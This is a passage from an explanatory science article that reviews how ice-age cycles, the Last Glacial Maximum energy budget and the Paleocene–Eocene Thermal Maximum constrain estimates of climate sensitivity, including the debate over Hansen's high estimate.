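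The researchers who commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on links between ancient climate shifts* agreed on this but interpreted the findings somewhat differently. Carrie Lear of Cardiff University said the papers did not change estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases but, in her view, showed that small changes can push ice sheets past a threshold. Richard Allan of the University of Reading accepted that greenhouse gases were not the main cause of this ancient cooling, and called that "not altogether unexpected". He noted that North and South America had only just joined, so ocean currents, weather and vegetation worked differently. Greenhouse gases took on a leading role later, once there was ice on the northern continents, by amplifying the orbital cycles.

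Raymond Pierrehumbert of the University of Oxford, who gave the most detailed assessment, summed up the Allan Hills project as "Good data from bad ice", praised the care behind it, and warned that new techniques can bring surprises. The data average over several cycles, so the trends are much smaller than the 100 ppm swing within one cycle, and far smaller than the 150 ppm that people have added. On Pierrehumbert's reading, the data appear to rule out a long decline in carbon dioxide as the cause of the 100,000-year rhythm, unless the climate is extraordinarily sensitive. The link with ocean heat is only a correlation, because a cooler ocean is part of a cooler climate and a third factor could have caused both. Since the ice record doesn't cover the whole Pliocene, the growth of the northern ice sheets could have been a delayed response to an earlier fall in carbon dioxide.

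Pierrehumbert did not find the results reassuring. The older, higher estimates put carbon dioxide in the Pliocene at about today's level, and researchers had already struggled to explain why the north had no ice sheets then. If the level was lower, the climate changed a great deal for reasons that nobody yet understands.

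## What the glacial cycles show about the response to carbon dioxide

The ice ages are the largest climate swings for which researchers have air samples, so the carbon dioxide level is the least uncertain part of the evidence. Separating the effect of carbon dioxide from those of ice sheets, dust and other gases is harder because they all changed at the same time, and researchers still disagree about how cold the planet became.

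### Sunlight and the orbit

Three slow cycles change how sunlight falls on the Earth. The tilt of the Earth's axis, or obliquity, varies by a couple of degrees every 41,000 years. More tilt means stronger summers in both hemispheres, mostly at high latitudes. Precession, a wobble of the axis, changes the time of year when the Earth is closest to the Sun, in a cycle of roughly 21,000 years. When the Earth is closest in June, northern summers are stronger and southern summers weaker. Eccentricity, the orbit's departure from a circle, rises and falls over about 100,000 years. It controls how strong the effect of precession is, because the season of closest approach hardly matters when the orbit is nearly circular.

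Tilt and precession move sunlight between seasons and latitudes without changing the total that the planet receives in a year. Eccentricity (e) changes the total slightly, in proportion to 1/√(1 − e²). It is now about 0.017 and has reached about 0.058. An increase from 0.017 to 0.058 adds 0.15% to the year's sunlight, or about 0.4 W/m² of absorbed energy. For the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM), Sherwood and colleagues put the global annual difference from preindustrial times at only about 0.1 W/m², although sunlight in particular regions and seasons was 3 to 9 W/m² weaker.

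Earth's orbit affects the ice ages mainly through northern summers. Winters in Arctic Canada are cold enough for snow in any orbit, so an ice sheet can start to grow there if the summer is too cool to melt all the winter's snow.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether precession or tilt ends an ice age. Matching the date of each ending to one cycle or the other is difficult, because precession repeats about every 21,000 years and half a tilt cycle lasts about 20,500, so the dates would have to be more precise than ocean mud usually allows. *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity, and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100-kyr glacial cycles* (Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues, 2025) looked at the shape of each ending instead. It used oxygen isotopes in seabed shells as a record of ice volume, and measured the time from the fastest melting to the peak of the warm interval that followed.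 That time was longer when the peaks in precession and tilt were further apart, as expected if the two had different roles. The offset between the peaks explained 74–88% of the variation in that time, depending on the record and timescale, and the method works even when the dates are wrong by as much as 10,000 years.

Barker and colleagues conclude that precession matters more for starting the melt, while tilt matters more for when the warm interval peaks and when new ice begins to grow. They attribute this difference to the latitude of the ice. At full size, the northern ice sheets reached south of 55° N, where precession dominates the changes in summer sunlight. New ice sheets start north of about 70° N, where tilt matters more.

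Only 10 of the 45 precession peaks in the past 950,000 years ended an ice age. In 25 of the 45, tilt was rising when northern summers began to strengthen, or started to rise within 2,000 years. In the past 900,000 years, each ice age ended at the first of these 25 peaks to follow a minimum in eccentricity. Low eccentricity weakens precession for a while, which gives the ice sheets time to spread so far south that even a modest increase in summer sunlight can destabilise them.

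The rule is simple, but Barker and colleagues derived it from the same ten endings that it explains, and it needs the 2,000-year allowance to fit one of them. It also fails before 900,000 years ago. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *100-kyr climate cycles caused by 2.4-Myr eccentricity-modulated carbon cycles*, describe the mechanism of the 100,000-year cycle as still debated. They find that the cycle is related to precession and not significantly to tilt, and they give the carbon cycle a larger role in it.

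More important for climate sensitivity, the size of the climate's response doesn't match the size of the orbital forcing. A little over 400,000 years ago, Earth's orbit was nearly circular, so precession had little effect on sunlight. Yet more ice melted then than at the ends of other ice ages when precession had a much stronger effect. Most of the change must have come from amplification within the climate system.

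### From northern summers to a warmer planet

In *Global warming preceded by increasing carbon dioxide concentrations during the last deglaciation*, Shakun, Clark and colleagues (2012) proposed a sequence of events for the end of the last ice age. From about 21,500 years ago, stronger summer sunlight gradually warmed the northern middle and high latitudes. By 19,000 years ago the ice sheets were retreating and the sea was rising. Fresh meltwater weakened the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat from the southern hemisphere to the northern. With less heat leaving it, the south warmed. About 17,500 years ago the Southern Ocean began to release carbon dioxide, which spread through the atmosphere and warmed both hemispheres.

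The first part of the sequence rests on relatively few temperature records from the far north, and Shakun and colleagues say more are needed. Nobody is sure how the ocean released the carbon. Retreating sea ice, a shift in the southern winds and a slowdown in the sinking of dead plankton could each have contributed.

The rise in carbon dioxide explains how a change in northern summers could warm the entire planet. Precession strengthens summers in one hemisphere while weakening them in the other. Shrinking ice sheets expose darker ground, which amplifies the warming mostly in the north, while greenhouse gases amplify it worldwide.

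### Carbon dioxide that rises after temperature

In Antarctic ice cores, temperature usually starts to rise before carbon dioxide does. Many people have taken this as proof that carbon dioxide is an effect of warming and so can't be a cause of it.

The often-quoted figure of 800 years for the lag of carbon dioxide behind Antarctic temperature comes from *Timing of Atmospheric CO2 and Antarctic Temperature Changes Across Termination III* (Caillon, Severinghaus and colleagues, 2003), which studied the end of an ice age about 240,000 years ago in a core from Vostok, East Antarctica. The age gap between the air bubbles and the ice around them is uncertain there by 1,000 years or more, so comparing carbon dioxide in the bubbles with temperature from the ice can't reliably show which rose first. The team therefore looked for a record of temperature in the bubbles themselves, and found that argon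 isotopes rose and fell very much as the temperature had. They then shifted the carbon dioxide record until it best fit the argon record, which gave a lag of 800 years, give or take 200.

The main weakness is that Caillon and colleagues did not know why argon should follow temperature, and models of the snowpack had predicted a change in the opposite direction. They thought the argon might have lagged behind the temperature, which would make the true delay longer than 800 years. Others have concluded from their work that carbon dioxide did not contribute to the warming, but Caillon and colleagues did not. The warming lasted about 5,000 years, so carbon dioxide could have contributed to the last 4,200. They also inferred that carbon dioxide rose before the northern ice sheets melted.

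Researchers have since dated the end of the last glacial period more precisely. Parrenin and colleagues (2013) analysed the Dome C core, using nitrogen isotopes to estimate how deep in the snowpack the air was when the ice trapped it. Chowdhry Beeman, Gest and colleagues (2019) report those results in *Antarctic temperature and CO2*. Carbon dioxide and Antarctic temperature began rising at the same time, to within about 160 years. Carbon dioxide lagged temperature by about 260 years when the warming paused, some 14,500 years ago, and by about 500 years when the warming ended.

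Chowdhry Beeman and colleagues repeated the comparison with temperature records from five cores and a more detailed carbon dioxide record from West Antarctica, where the air is only about 500 years younger than the ice even at the LGM. Antarctica most likely started warming 570 years before carbon dioxide started rising (with a 68% range of 127 to 751), and stopped warming 532 years before carbon dioxide stopped rising. Neither clearly led at the two turning points in between. Only the lag at the end is distinguishable from zero with 95% confidence. So carbon dioxide probably did lag at the start, contrary to what Parrenin and colleagues had found, but there was no constant delay of 800 years.

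All of these studies compare carbon dioxide with the temperature of Antarctica, which is a small part of the planet. Shakun and colleagues averaged 80 temperature records from around the world, 67 from the sea and 13 from land, most of them dated by radiocarbon. To allow for errors, they made 1,000 versions of the average with slightly different dates and temperatures. Carbon dioxide rose before global temperature in 90% of the versions and after it in 6%. On average, global temperature lagged carbon dioxide by 460 ± 340 years. The southern hemisphere probably warmed before carbon dioxide rose, and the northern hemisphere about 720 years after.

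Carbon dioxide likely led global temperature, but this is not certain. When Shakun and colleagues included methane and nitrous oxide, the lag of temperature behind the gases shrank to 250 ± 340 years. In Scientific American's *What Thawed the Last Ice Age?*, the paleoclimatologist Lowell Stott objected that the timings were too close to tell which came first. Shakun and colleagues also found about 0.3 °C of global warming before carbon dioxide began to rise, and they accept that carbon dioxide was not the trigger.

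It doesn't have to be the trigger to cause warming. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way whether it came out of an ocean or a power station. The gas rose by 94 ppm between the LGM and preindustrial times, while the planet warmed by about 5 °C, which is roughly 19 ppm per degree. Suppose that stronger summers and shrinking ice warm the planet by 1 °C, and the ocean then releases 19 ppm. Starting from 190 ppm, the extra forcing is:

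5.35 × ln(209/190) = 0.5 W/m²

If the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is 3 °C, that causes another 0.4 °C of warming. The ocean releases 7 ppm more, which adds a little over 0.1 °C, and so on. The steps keep shrinking, and the total levels off at about 1.6 °C. In this example, carbon dioxide rises because of the first degree of warming and then causes the remaining 0.6 °C. (In reality, the amount released also depends on ocean currents, so the ratio wouldn't be constant.)

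A warming ocean can't be the source of today's extra carbon dioxide. The world has warmed by a little over 1 °C since the nineteenth century, which by the same ratio would account for roughly 20 ppm, and much of that would take centuries to emerge. Carbon dioxide has risen by more than 140 ppm. Caillon and colleagues point out that the order is different this time because people added the gas first.

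### Natural change in the past

The climate has always changed naturally, and a related argument is that the present change is therefore probably natural too. This would follow only if the natural causes of past changes were at work now, which researchers can check.

Changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt are slowly favouring another ice age, because the tilt is decreasing and summers at high northern latitudes are weakening. Barker and colleagues estimate that, without the carbon dioxide people have added, new ice sheets would grow fastest about 7,700 years from now, and no later than 11,000 years from now. Researchers disagree considerably about the date, and some models put the next ice age tens of thousands of years away even at natural levels of carbon dioxide. These orbital changes would not warm the planet by a degree in a century and a half.

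The recent warming has also been faster. The last ice age ended with about 5 °C of warming over 7,000 years, an average of 0.07 °C per century, while warming since the 1870s has averaged about 0.7 °C per century. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier warming came in two main steps, each faster than the average, and old records blur rapid changes. The rate alone therefore doesn't prove that people are responsible. Better evidence is that changes in Earth's orbit can't explain the recent warming, and that the Sun and volcanoes together have contributed almost nothing since 1750.

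Past changes this large are also hard to reconcile with a climate that barely responds to carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues calculated that with an ECS of only 1 °C, the ice sheets would have needed a forcing of about −8 W/m², in addition to the forcing from greenhouse gases, to make the LGM even 3 °C colder than preindustrial times. A cooling that small is at the very edge of the evidence, and most estimates of the ice sheets' forcing are between −2 and −4 W/m².

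### The energy budget of the Last Glacial Maximum

To estimate sensitivity from the LGM, researchers add up everything that altered the energy balance, then compare the total with the cooling. Sherwood and colleagues used these values:

| Forcing | Difference from preindustrial times | W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 190 ppm instead of 284 | −2.27 |
| Methane | 375 parts per billion instead of 808 | −0.57 |
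| Nitrous oxide | 200 parts per billion instead of 273 | −0.28 |
| Ice sheets | Brighter and higher land surface, lower sea level | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Vegetation | Different plant cover | −1.1 ± 0.6 |
| Dust | Dustier air | −1.0 ± 1.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | | −8.43 ± 2 |

The figures for the three gases are the most reliable. Sherwood and colleagues took the concentrations from ice cores, applied standard radiation formulas, and added 5% for the way land surfaces and the lower atmosphere adjust to the gases. They increased the methane figure by a further 45% because methane also affects ozone and stratospheric water vapour.

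The other three forcings account for more than 60% of the total and are much less certain. Published estimates for the ice sheets range from −1.6 to −5.2 W/m². The weakest comes from a model in which clouds hide much of the ice, so its brightness matters less. There is no reliable global map of vegetation at the LGM. Estimates for dust range from slightly positive to −2.0 W/m², partly because the effect depends on the size and shape of the grains. Some researchers would also include the sea floor exposed around the continents, which reflected more sunlight than the water had. This would bring the total closer to −10 W/m². Sherwood and colleagues chose an error of ±2 W/m² (one standard deviation) for the total, which is wider than the individual errors imply, because the forcings may not simply add together.

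With the planet close to equilibrium, ΔN is zero, and the energy balance equation gives the feedback parameter:

λ = −ΔF/ΔT = −(−8.43)/(−5) = −1.69 W/m² per °C

At 4.0 W/m² for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the sensitivity is then:

ECS = 4.0/1.69 = 2.4 °C

This calculation assumes that feedbacks were as strong in the ice age as they are today. Sherwood and colleagues suspected that they weren't. After allowing for that and for the slowness of some responses, they put the most likely value at 2.5 °C.

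Carbon dioxide supplied only 27% of the total forcing, and the three gases together 37%. That may seem inconsistent with a result from Shakun and colleagues. They ran a climate model through the end of the ice age, first with every forcing, then with only the greenhouse gases changing, then with only the orbit changing. At the locations of their 80 records, the gases alone reproduced most of the warming, and the orbit alone very little. But most of those locations are in the ocean, far from the ice sheets, where the ice had its strongest effect. (The model's response to carbon dioxide is also part of its own physics, so the experiment can't serve as a separate measurement of climate sensitivity.)

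### How cold the ice age was

Sherwood and colleagues assumed a cooling of 5 ± 1 °C. Two other reconstructions differ from each other by more than that 1 °C error. Tierney and colleagues (2020) estimated 6.1 °C, and Annan and colleagues (2022) estimated 4.5 ± 1.7 °C.

Because proxy measurements are sparse and unevenly spread, both teams used data assimilation, a statistical method that produces a global map by adjusting a set of climate-model simulations to fit the measurements. Tierney and colleagues started with simulations from a single model and used only chemical proxies from the sea. Annan and colleagues started with simulations from many models and used a wider range of proxies, including some from land. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from the choice of starting simulations. Where there are few measurements, the final map depends heavily on those simulations.

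The table shows how the ECS estimate changes with the cooling, for Sherwood and colleagues' central forcing and for forcings 2 W/m² weaker and stronger.

| Cooling | ECS if forcing is −6.4 W/m² | ECS if forcing is −8.4 W/m² | ECS if forcing is −10.4 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.7 °C |
| 5 °C | 3.1 °C | 2.4 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 6 °C | 3.7 °C | 2.8 °C | 2.3 °C |
| 7 °C | 4.4 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.7 °C |

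Assuming 6 °C of ice-age cooling instead of 4.5 °C raises the central estimate by 0.7 °C. The uncertainty in the forcing matters more. With 5 °C of cooling, it allows estimates from 1.9 to 3.1 °C, so even an exact measurement of the cooling would leave a wide range.

The LGM is still good evidence against a very high sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues calculate that an ECS of 6 °C would require the planet to have cooled by about 7 °C, with only about 3 °C of that due to the ice sheets and the other remaining forcings. Those forcings would then have to total about −2 W/m², less than half of what researchers have estimated. A sensitivity that was much lower in cold climates than it is today could also help to reconcile the numbers. The team considered the ice-age cooling strong evidence against an ECS above 4.5 °C.

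### Why Hansen's estimate is twice as high

The method is more than 30 years old. Lorius and colleagues (1990) used the Vostok core to compare ice-age temperatures with greenhouse gases and other forcings, and estimated 3–4 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. Hoffert and Covey (1992) combined data from the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) and the much warmer mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, and got 2.3 ± 0.9 °C. Schmittner and colleagues (2011) also got 2.3 °C, by comparing LGM reconstructions with climate-model simulations. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate said at the time that this result might well be too low and that the team had been too confident in it.

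In *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011), the climate scientist James Hansen and a colleague estimated global temperature changes by halving those recorded in Antarctica and multiplying those in the deep ocean by 1.5. This gave 5 °C of cooling at the LGM. They found that a sensitivity of 0.75 °C per W/m² fitted the whole 800,000-year record well, except for the warmest intervals at Dome C, so they put ECS at 3 ± 0.5 °C. They called their error estimate partly subjective and said the global temperature changes were the greatest uncertainty. Hansen's later paper, *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), used 4.5 °C of cooling instead.

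*Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2023) raised the estimate to 1.2 ± 0.3 °C per W/m², or 4.8 ± 1.2 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide (error ranges are two standard deviations). Its main change was to use 7.0 °C of cooling, from a newer reconstruction of the coldest few thousand years, and it did not present a new archive or mechanism.

The larger cooling explains only part of the difference from Sherwood and colleagues' estimate. With a forcing of −8.43 W/m², 7 °C of cooling gives an ECS of 3.3 °C. For the same cooling to give 1.2 °C per W/m², the forcing has to be about −5.8 W/m². Hansen's method counts greenhouse gases and surface brightness as forcings, and treats dust as a feedback. Counting only the greenhouse gases and ice sheets from Sherwood and colleagues' list gives a forcing of −6.3 W/m², and 7 °C of cooling then gives an ECS of 4.4 °C. The larger cooling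 and smaller forcing together account for most of the gap between 2.4 and 4.8 °C.

Dust can be treated as a forcing or a feedback. Dust levels respond quickly to changes in wind and rainfall, which is a reason to call dust a feedback. But ice-age air was unusually dusty, and preindustrial air held far less dust. Future warming can't remove dust that has already gone, so a climate sensitivity that counts its effect as a feedback may be too high for the warming ahead.

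Critics have focused on the temperature. *Hansen's latest overheated global warming claims are based on poor science (2023)*, a post on the blog of the climatologist Judith Curry, notes that 7.0 °C is 56% more than the 4.5 °C Hansen used earlier, and that it comes from only one of the three studies he cites for it. Using the 6.1 °C from Tierney and colleagues, another of the three, would lower the estimate of climate sensitivity to about 4.2 °C, even with Hansen's smaller forcing.

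Piers Forster, a lead author of the climate sensitivity chapter in the latest IPCC report, told E&E News (*James Hansen is back with another dire climate warning*) that the paper "adds very little to the literature". He called some of its methods "quite subjective" and objected to its treatment of the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which he co-wrote. The climatologist Michael Mann wrote that Hansen's team was far outside the mainstream, which was fine in itself, but had not met the standard of proof for overturning the prevailing view.

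Hansen's central estimate of 4.8 °C is just within the IPCC's range of 2–5 °C, and being outside the mainstream is weak evidence that an estimate is wrong. The stronger objection is that his estimate needs both a cooling near the top of the published range and a forcing well below Sherwood and colleagues' central value. Either is plausible, but both together are less likely. The ice sheets also altered where the cooling was concentrated, which simple calculations like these leave out. Carbon Brief's *Ice age analysis suggests worst case global warming is less likely* describes this as a further reason to doubt the highest values.

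## What the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum shows about a large carbon release

The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) resembles what people are doing now more closely than the ice ages do, because a large mass of carbon entered the air and ocean and the planet then warmed by about 5 °C. There were also no large ice sheets, so researchers don't have to estimate their effect, which is the most disputed part of the ice-age energy budget. But they do have to infer the amount and source of the carbon, and their estimates of the amount still differ by a factor of two or more.

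### The traces it left

James Kennett and Lowell Stott discovered the event in 1991, in mud from the seafloor off Antarctica. The shells of foraminifera showed sharp drops in heavy oxygen, a sign of warming, and in heavy carbon. Kennett and Stott (1995), in *Terminal Paleocene Mass Extinction in the Deep Sea*, estimated that 30–50% of bottom-dwelling foraminifera species went extinct, while plankton near the surface were almost unaffected. At first they suspected a sudden change in ocean circulation. Researchers have since found evidence of the event in every ocean basin and on all the major land masses, and now attribute it to a release of carbon.

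The drop in heavy carbon is the main evidence for that release. Living things take up carbon-12 more readily than carbon-13, so organic matter, and the methane that microbes make from it, contain relatively little carbon-13. When this carbon entered the air and ocean, it lowered the proportion of carbon-13 everywhere. According to *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2026), the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12 fell by 3–4 parts per thousand, probably within 1,000 to 5,000 years. It then stayed low for at least 100,000 years and took another 50,000 to 135,000 years to recover.

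Carbonate on the sea floor also dissolved. Shells normally pile up on the bottom, except in very deep water, where they dissolve as fast as they arrive. Added carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic and moves the upper boundary of this deep zone upward, so at many sites shell-rich mud gives way to clay. *Carbon dioxide forcing alone insufficient to explain Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum warming* (Zeebe, Zachos and Dickens, 2009) reports that the boundary rose by at least 2 km in the Atlantic but by only a few hundred metres in the Pacific. At one group of Atlantic sites, carbonate took more than 70,000 years to return to its earlier level.

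Boron isotopes in shells give a more direct measure of acidity near the surface. *Very large release of mostly volcanic carbon during the Palaeocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Gutjahr, Ridgwell and colleagues, 2017) found that pH fell by about 0.27, with a possible range of 0.18 to 0.41. A fall of 0.27 means the concentration of hydrogen ions, which make water acidic, rose by 86%.

Researchers estimate temperatures with the same methods they use for later periods, but ocean acidity complicates the results. Shells that grow in more acidic water take up more oxygen-18, which makes the water look colder than it was. *Spatial patterns of climate change across the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Tierney, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that allowing for this raised its estimate of the global warming from 4.7 to 5.6 °C.

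### How much carbon, and from where

The isotope shift can't reveal the mass of carbon on its own, because a little carbon with very little carbon-13 has the same effect as a lot of carbon with slightly less than normal. A simple mass balance shows the trade-off:

added carbon = C × (before − after) ÷ (after − source)

C is the carbon already in the air, ocean and living things. The other terms are carbon isotope values in parts per thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that C was 40,000 billion tonnes, with an average value of 0 before the event and −3 after it. The isotope values for the three sources below come from Gutjahr and colleagues.

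| Source | Isotope value | Carbon needed (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen methane under the sea floor | −60 | 2,100 |
| Permafrost | −26 | 5,200 |
| Gas from magma | −6 | 40,000 |

(The full calculation is more complicated, because weathering and burial add and remove carbon throughout the event.) To choose between the sources, researchers need a separate estimate of the mass of carbon released, which they get from the ocean's acidity.

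Zeebe and colleagues estimated the size of the release from how much seafloor carbonate dissolved. Dissolving carbonate neutralises added carbon dioxide, and each molecule of the gas takes about 0.9 molecules of carbonate. They estimated that the Pacific floor between 3.5 and 4.5 km deep had enough carbonate available to neutralise about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon. Yet the boundary there rose by less than about 300 metres, so most of that carbonate survived. In their model, the initial release could therefore be no more than about 3,000 billion tonnes. For so little carbon to cause the isotope shift, its source had to have an isotope value below −50, which suggests methane from frozen deposits.

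A release of 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon would have raised carbon dioxide from about 1,000 to 1,700 ppm. When Zeebe and colleagues studied the event, the accepted range for climate sensitivity was 1.5–4.5 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. That range explains only 1 to 3.5 °C of warming, but the temperature records then available indicated 5 to 9 °C. Zeebe and colleagues concluded that unknown processes had caused much of the warming, and that forecasts of future warming would need to account for them.

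Gutjahr and colleagues instead estimated the mass from the acidity of the surface water. They measured boron and carbon isotopes in the same shells from a site in the northeast Atlantic, then added carbon to a computer model until its ocean matched the acidity inferred from the shells. This took about 10,200 billion tonnes, or about 12,000 with an alternative dating of the core in which the acidic conditions lasted longer. From the isotope shift, they then calculated that the source had an average value of −11, or −17 if the true shift was as large as 4 parts per thousand. A mixture of 75% gas from magma and 25% carbon from permafrost would give −11, and a mixture of 90% gas from magma and 10% carbon from frozen methane would give roughly the same value.

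Volcanism is a plausible source of the carbon. Around this time, as the North Atlantic opened, enormous volumes of magma poured out as lava or pushed between layers of sediment. Gutjahr and colleagues calculate that the magma could have released 18,000–60,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Its heat would also have turned some of the organic matter in the sediments into methane. But the volcanism lasted several million years, and nobody knows how much of the gas came out during the roughly 50,000 years of the modelled release.

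Gutjahr and colleagues argue that a release this large fits the seafloor evidence if it was slow, although that evidence had seemed to rule it out. Over tens of thousands of years, weathering on land adds dissolved minerals to the sea, and these protect much of the carbonate on the seafloor even while the surface water stays acidified.

Harper, Hönisch and colleagues (2024), in *Long- and short-term coupling of sea surface temperature and atmospheric CO2*, estimated a smaller release. They used shells from the open North Pacific and a statistical model that combined boron, magnesium and oxygen measurements. They estimated that carbon dioxide was 1,185 ppm before the event and 2,473 ppm at its peak. To match this rise in their carbon-cycle model, they had to add about 5,800 billion tonnes, with 4,100 entering in the first 6,000 years and 1,700 over the next 140,000. The isotope shift implied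 that the released carbon had an isotope value of about −35, which is too low for gas from magma alone. Methane from baked sediments would fit, as would a mixture of volcanic gas, organic carbon and methane.

Harper and colleagues criticise the earlier estimate because the Atlantic site was near the volcanism and less typical of the global ocean, and because the release would have lasted longer than most other records suggest. Location can't fully explain the difference, though, because Haynes and colleagues used one of the same North Pacific sites and got 14,900 billion tonnes from the ratio of boron to calcium. The two estimates' error ranges also overlap. Gutjahr and colleagues need only 5,700 billion tonnes for the smallest fall in pH that their data allow. They doubted this result because their model then warmed by just 2.25 °C, but that objection is weak if the real climate was more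 sensitive than the model.

For now, the smaller estimate looks somewhat better founded, because it allows for more of the errors in the shell measurements and fits a rapid onset. But it isn't secure, because Harper and colleagues did not explore all the uncertainty in calculating emissions from carbon dioxide, and *Enhanced marine burial of terrestrial organic carbon through the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2026) identifies a sink that models have left out. Its measurements imply that coastal sediments buried carbon from land perhaps 10 to 50 times faster than before the event. If so, it would take a larger release to produce the same rise in carbon dioxide.

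The "volcanic" and "methane" explanations for the trigger differ less than their names suggest, since magma is also needed to bake carbon out of sediments. *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2025) traces a smaller release, shortly before the main one, largely to heated sediments. Land ecosystems probably added carbon after the warming began. The 2026 study of pollen and spores found that vegetation was badly disrupted within decades to centuries of the main release, and its modelling suggests that carbon lost from plants, soils and old organic matter amplified the event significantly.

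### The estimate of 6.5 °C per doubling

To estimate climate sensitivity from the PETM, researchers need to know the warming and the ratio of carbon dioxide during the event to carbon dioxide just before it, but not where the carbon came from. Comparing the PETM with the time just before it, instead of with the preindustrial climate, avoids most of the corrections for a dimmer Sun and differently placed continents.

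Tierney and colleagues used data assimilation, as others had for the Last Glacial Maximum. They began with 72 versions of the Eocene climate from a single model, run with 3 to 11 times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide and several configurations of Earth's orbit. Global temperature in these versions ranged from 24.6 to 41.7 °C. The team then adjusted them to fit 33 measurements from before the event and 35 from during it, from 27 locations in all.

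The result was 28.5 °C before the event and 34.1 °C during it, a warming of 5.6 °C (95% range 5.4–5.9 °C). The polar regions warmed by about 8 °C and low latitudes by about 5 °C. The team checked the maps against temperatures estimated from pollen, leaves and soils, which they had not used to make the maps. The maps accounted for 95% of the variation in those temperatures, compared with 70% for the average of the unadjusted simulations.

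The check supports the overall pattern, but the range of half a degree is probably too narrow. Earlier estimates based on measurements alone had an uncertainty of 3.4 °C, and much of the reduction depends on how one model represents the way temperatures in different places vary together. For the Last Glacial Maximum, most of a 1.6 °C disagreement came from using different starting simulations.

Tierney and colleagues recalculated carbon dioxide levels from boron records at the northeast Atlantic site and a North Pacific one. They got 1,120 ppm before the event (850–1,460) and 2,020 ppm during it (1,550–2,630). Those ranges nearly touch, but the ratio between the levels is much better known than either level, because some errors mostly cancel. For example, an error in the assumed boron content of the ancient ocean moves both levels in the same direction. The team put the rise at 0.86 doublings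 (0.76–0.97) and the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) at 6.5 °C (5.7–7.4 °C).

These numbers are consistent. At 6.5 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, 5.6 °C of warming corresponds to 0.86 doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 1.8 (2^0.86). The rise in carbon dioxide from 1,120 to 2,020 is also a factor of about 1.8.

Most of the disagreement about sensitivity comes from that ratio. The table applies the same 5.6 °C of warming to four pairs of carbon dioxide levels.

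| Source of the carbon dioxide levels | Before and during (ppm) | Ratio | Doublings | Warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeebe and colleagues (2009) | 1,000 and 1,700 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 7.3 °C |
| Tierney and colleagues | 1,120 and 2,020 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 6.6 °C |
| Harper and colleagues | 1,185 and 2,473 | 2.1 | 1.06 | 5.3 °C |
| Gutjahr and colleagues | 866 and 2,176 | 2.5 | 1.33 | 4.2 °C |

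These figures come from simply dividing central values. Harper and colleagues did the calculation with full error ranges, combining their own carbon dioxide estimates with the warming estimate from Tierney and colleagues, and got 5.7 °C (4.4–7.8 °C). For a smaller warming event about 54 million years ago, they got 5.1 °C (2.8–9.4 °C) using only Pacific temperatures.

Later estimates only partly solved the puzzle of 2009. They put the warming at the bottom of the old 5–9 °C range. With the carbon dioxide levels from Gutjahr and colleagues, a climate sensitivity of 3 °C produces 4.0 °C of warming, most of what the records show. With the levels from Tierney and colleagues, it produces only 2.6 °C, hardly more than with the 2009 figures. In that case more carbon can't explain the remaining warming, and Tierney and colleagues explain it with a more sensitive climate.

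An earlier paper by Inglis and colleagues, *Global mean surface temperature and climate sensitivity of the early Eocene* (2020), gave a much lower sensitivity of 3.6 °C for the PETM (2.3–4.7 °C at 66% confidence). It gave 4.5 °C for the period just before the PETM and 3.1 °C for a long warm interval a few million years later. It estimated temperatures of 26.3 °C before the PETM and 31.6 °C during it, a warming of 5.3 °C, so temperature isn't the main reason for the difference. Tierney and colleagues attribute the difference to the carbon dioxide levels, which Inglis and colleagues took from a model by Gutjahr and colleagues. Carbon dioxide doubles 1.3 times in that model, which Tierney and colleagues consider unlikely because the model's carbon dioxide depends heavily on its own sea temperatures and ocean chemistry.

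The two results also cover different temperature ranges. Inglis and colleagues describe theirs as average sensitivities between the ancient climate and today's. The 6.5 °C figure applies only to the warming from an already hot climate to a hotter one. If sensitivity increases with temperature, the average over the whole range should be lower than the figure for its hottest part.

Tierney and colleagues also assume that carbon dioxide was the only forcing, arguing that methane from the initial release would have turned into carbon dioxide within about a decade. That holds for a single burst, but vents or wetlands could have kept methane levels high for as long as they emitted it. At the LGM, methane and nitrous oxide supplied 37% as much forcing as carbon dioxide. If other gases added the same proportion during the PETM, the sensitivity estimate would fall from 6.5 to 4.7 °C, which is inside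 the usual range for the present climate. This is only an illustration, because no proxy measures methane that far back.

Harper and colleagues call the 6.5 °C figure an Earth system sensitivity. There were no large ice sheets to melt at the time, so the difference between Earth system sensitivity and equilibrium climate sensitivity matters less here than it does for the ice ages.

### Why a hotter climate may be more sensitive

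State dependence means that climate sensitivity varies with how warm or cold the planet already is. A climate that has lost ice and snow should be less sensitive, because it has less bright surface left to melt. Tierney and colleagues attribute most of the event's high sensitivity to clouds. They also found some seasonal snow in the Antarctic interior before the event, and its partial loss added to the warming there.

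In the climate model that Tierney and colleagues used, low clouds cover less area and become thinner as carbon dioxide rises, and these changes speed up at high carbon dioxide levels, so each degree of warming lets in a larger amount of additional sunlight than the one before. In the assimilated maps, cloud cover fell by 10–15% over the Southern Ocean and the northern middle latitudes.

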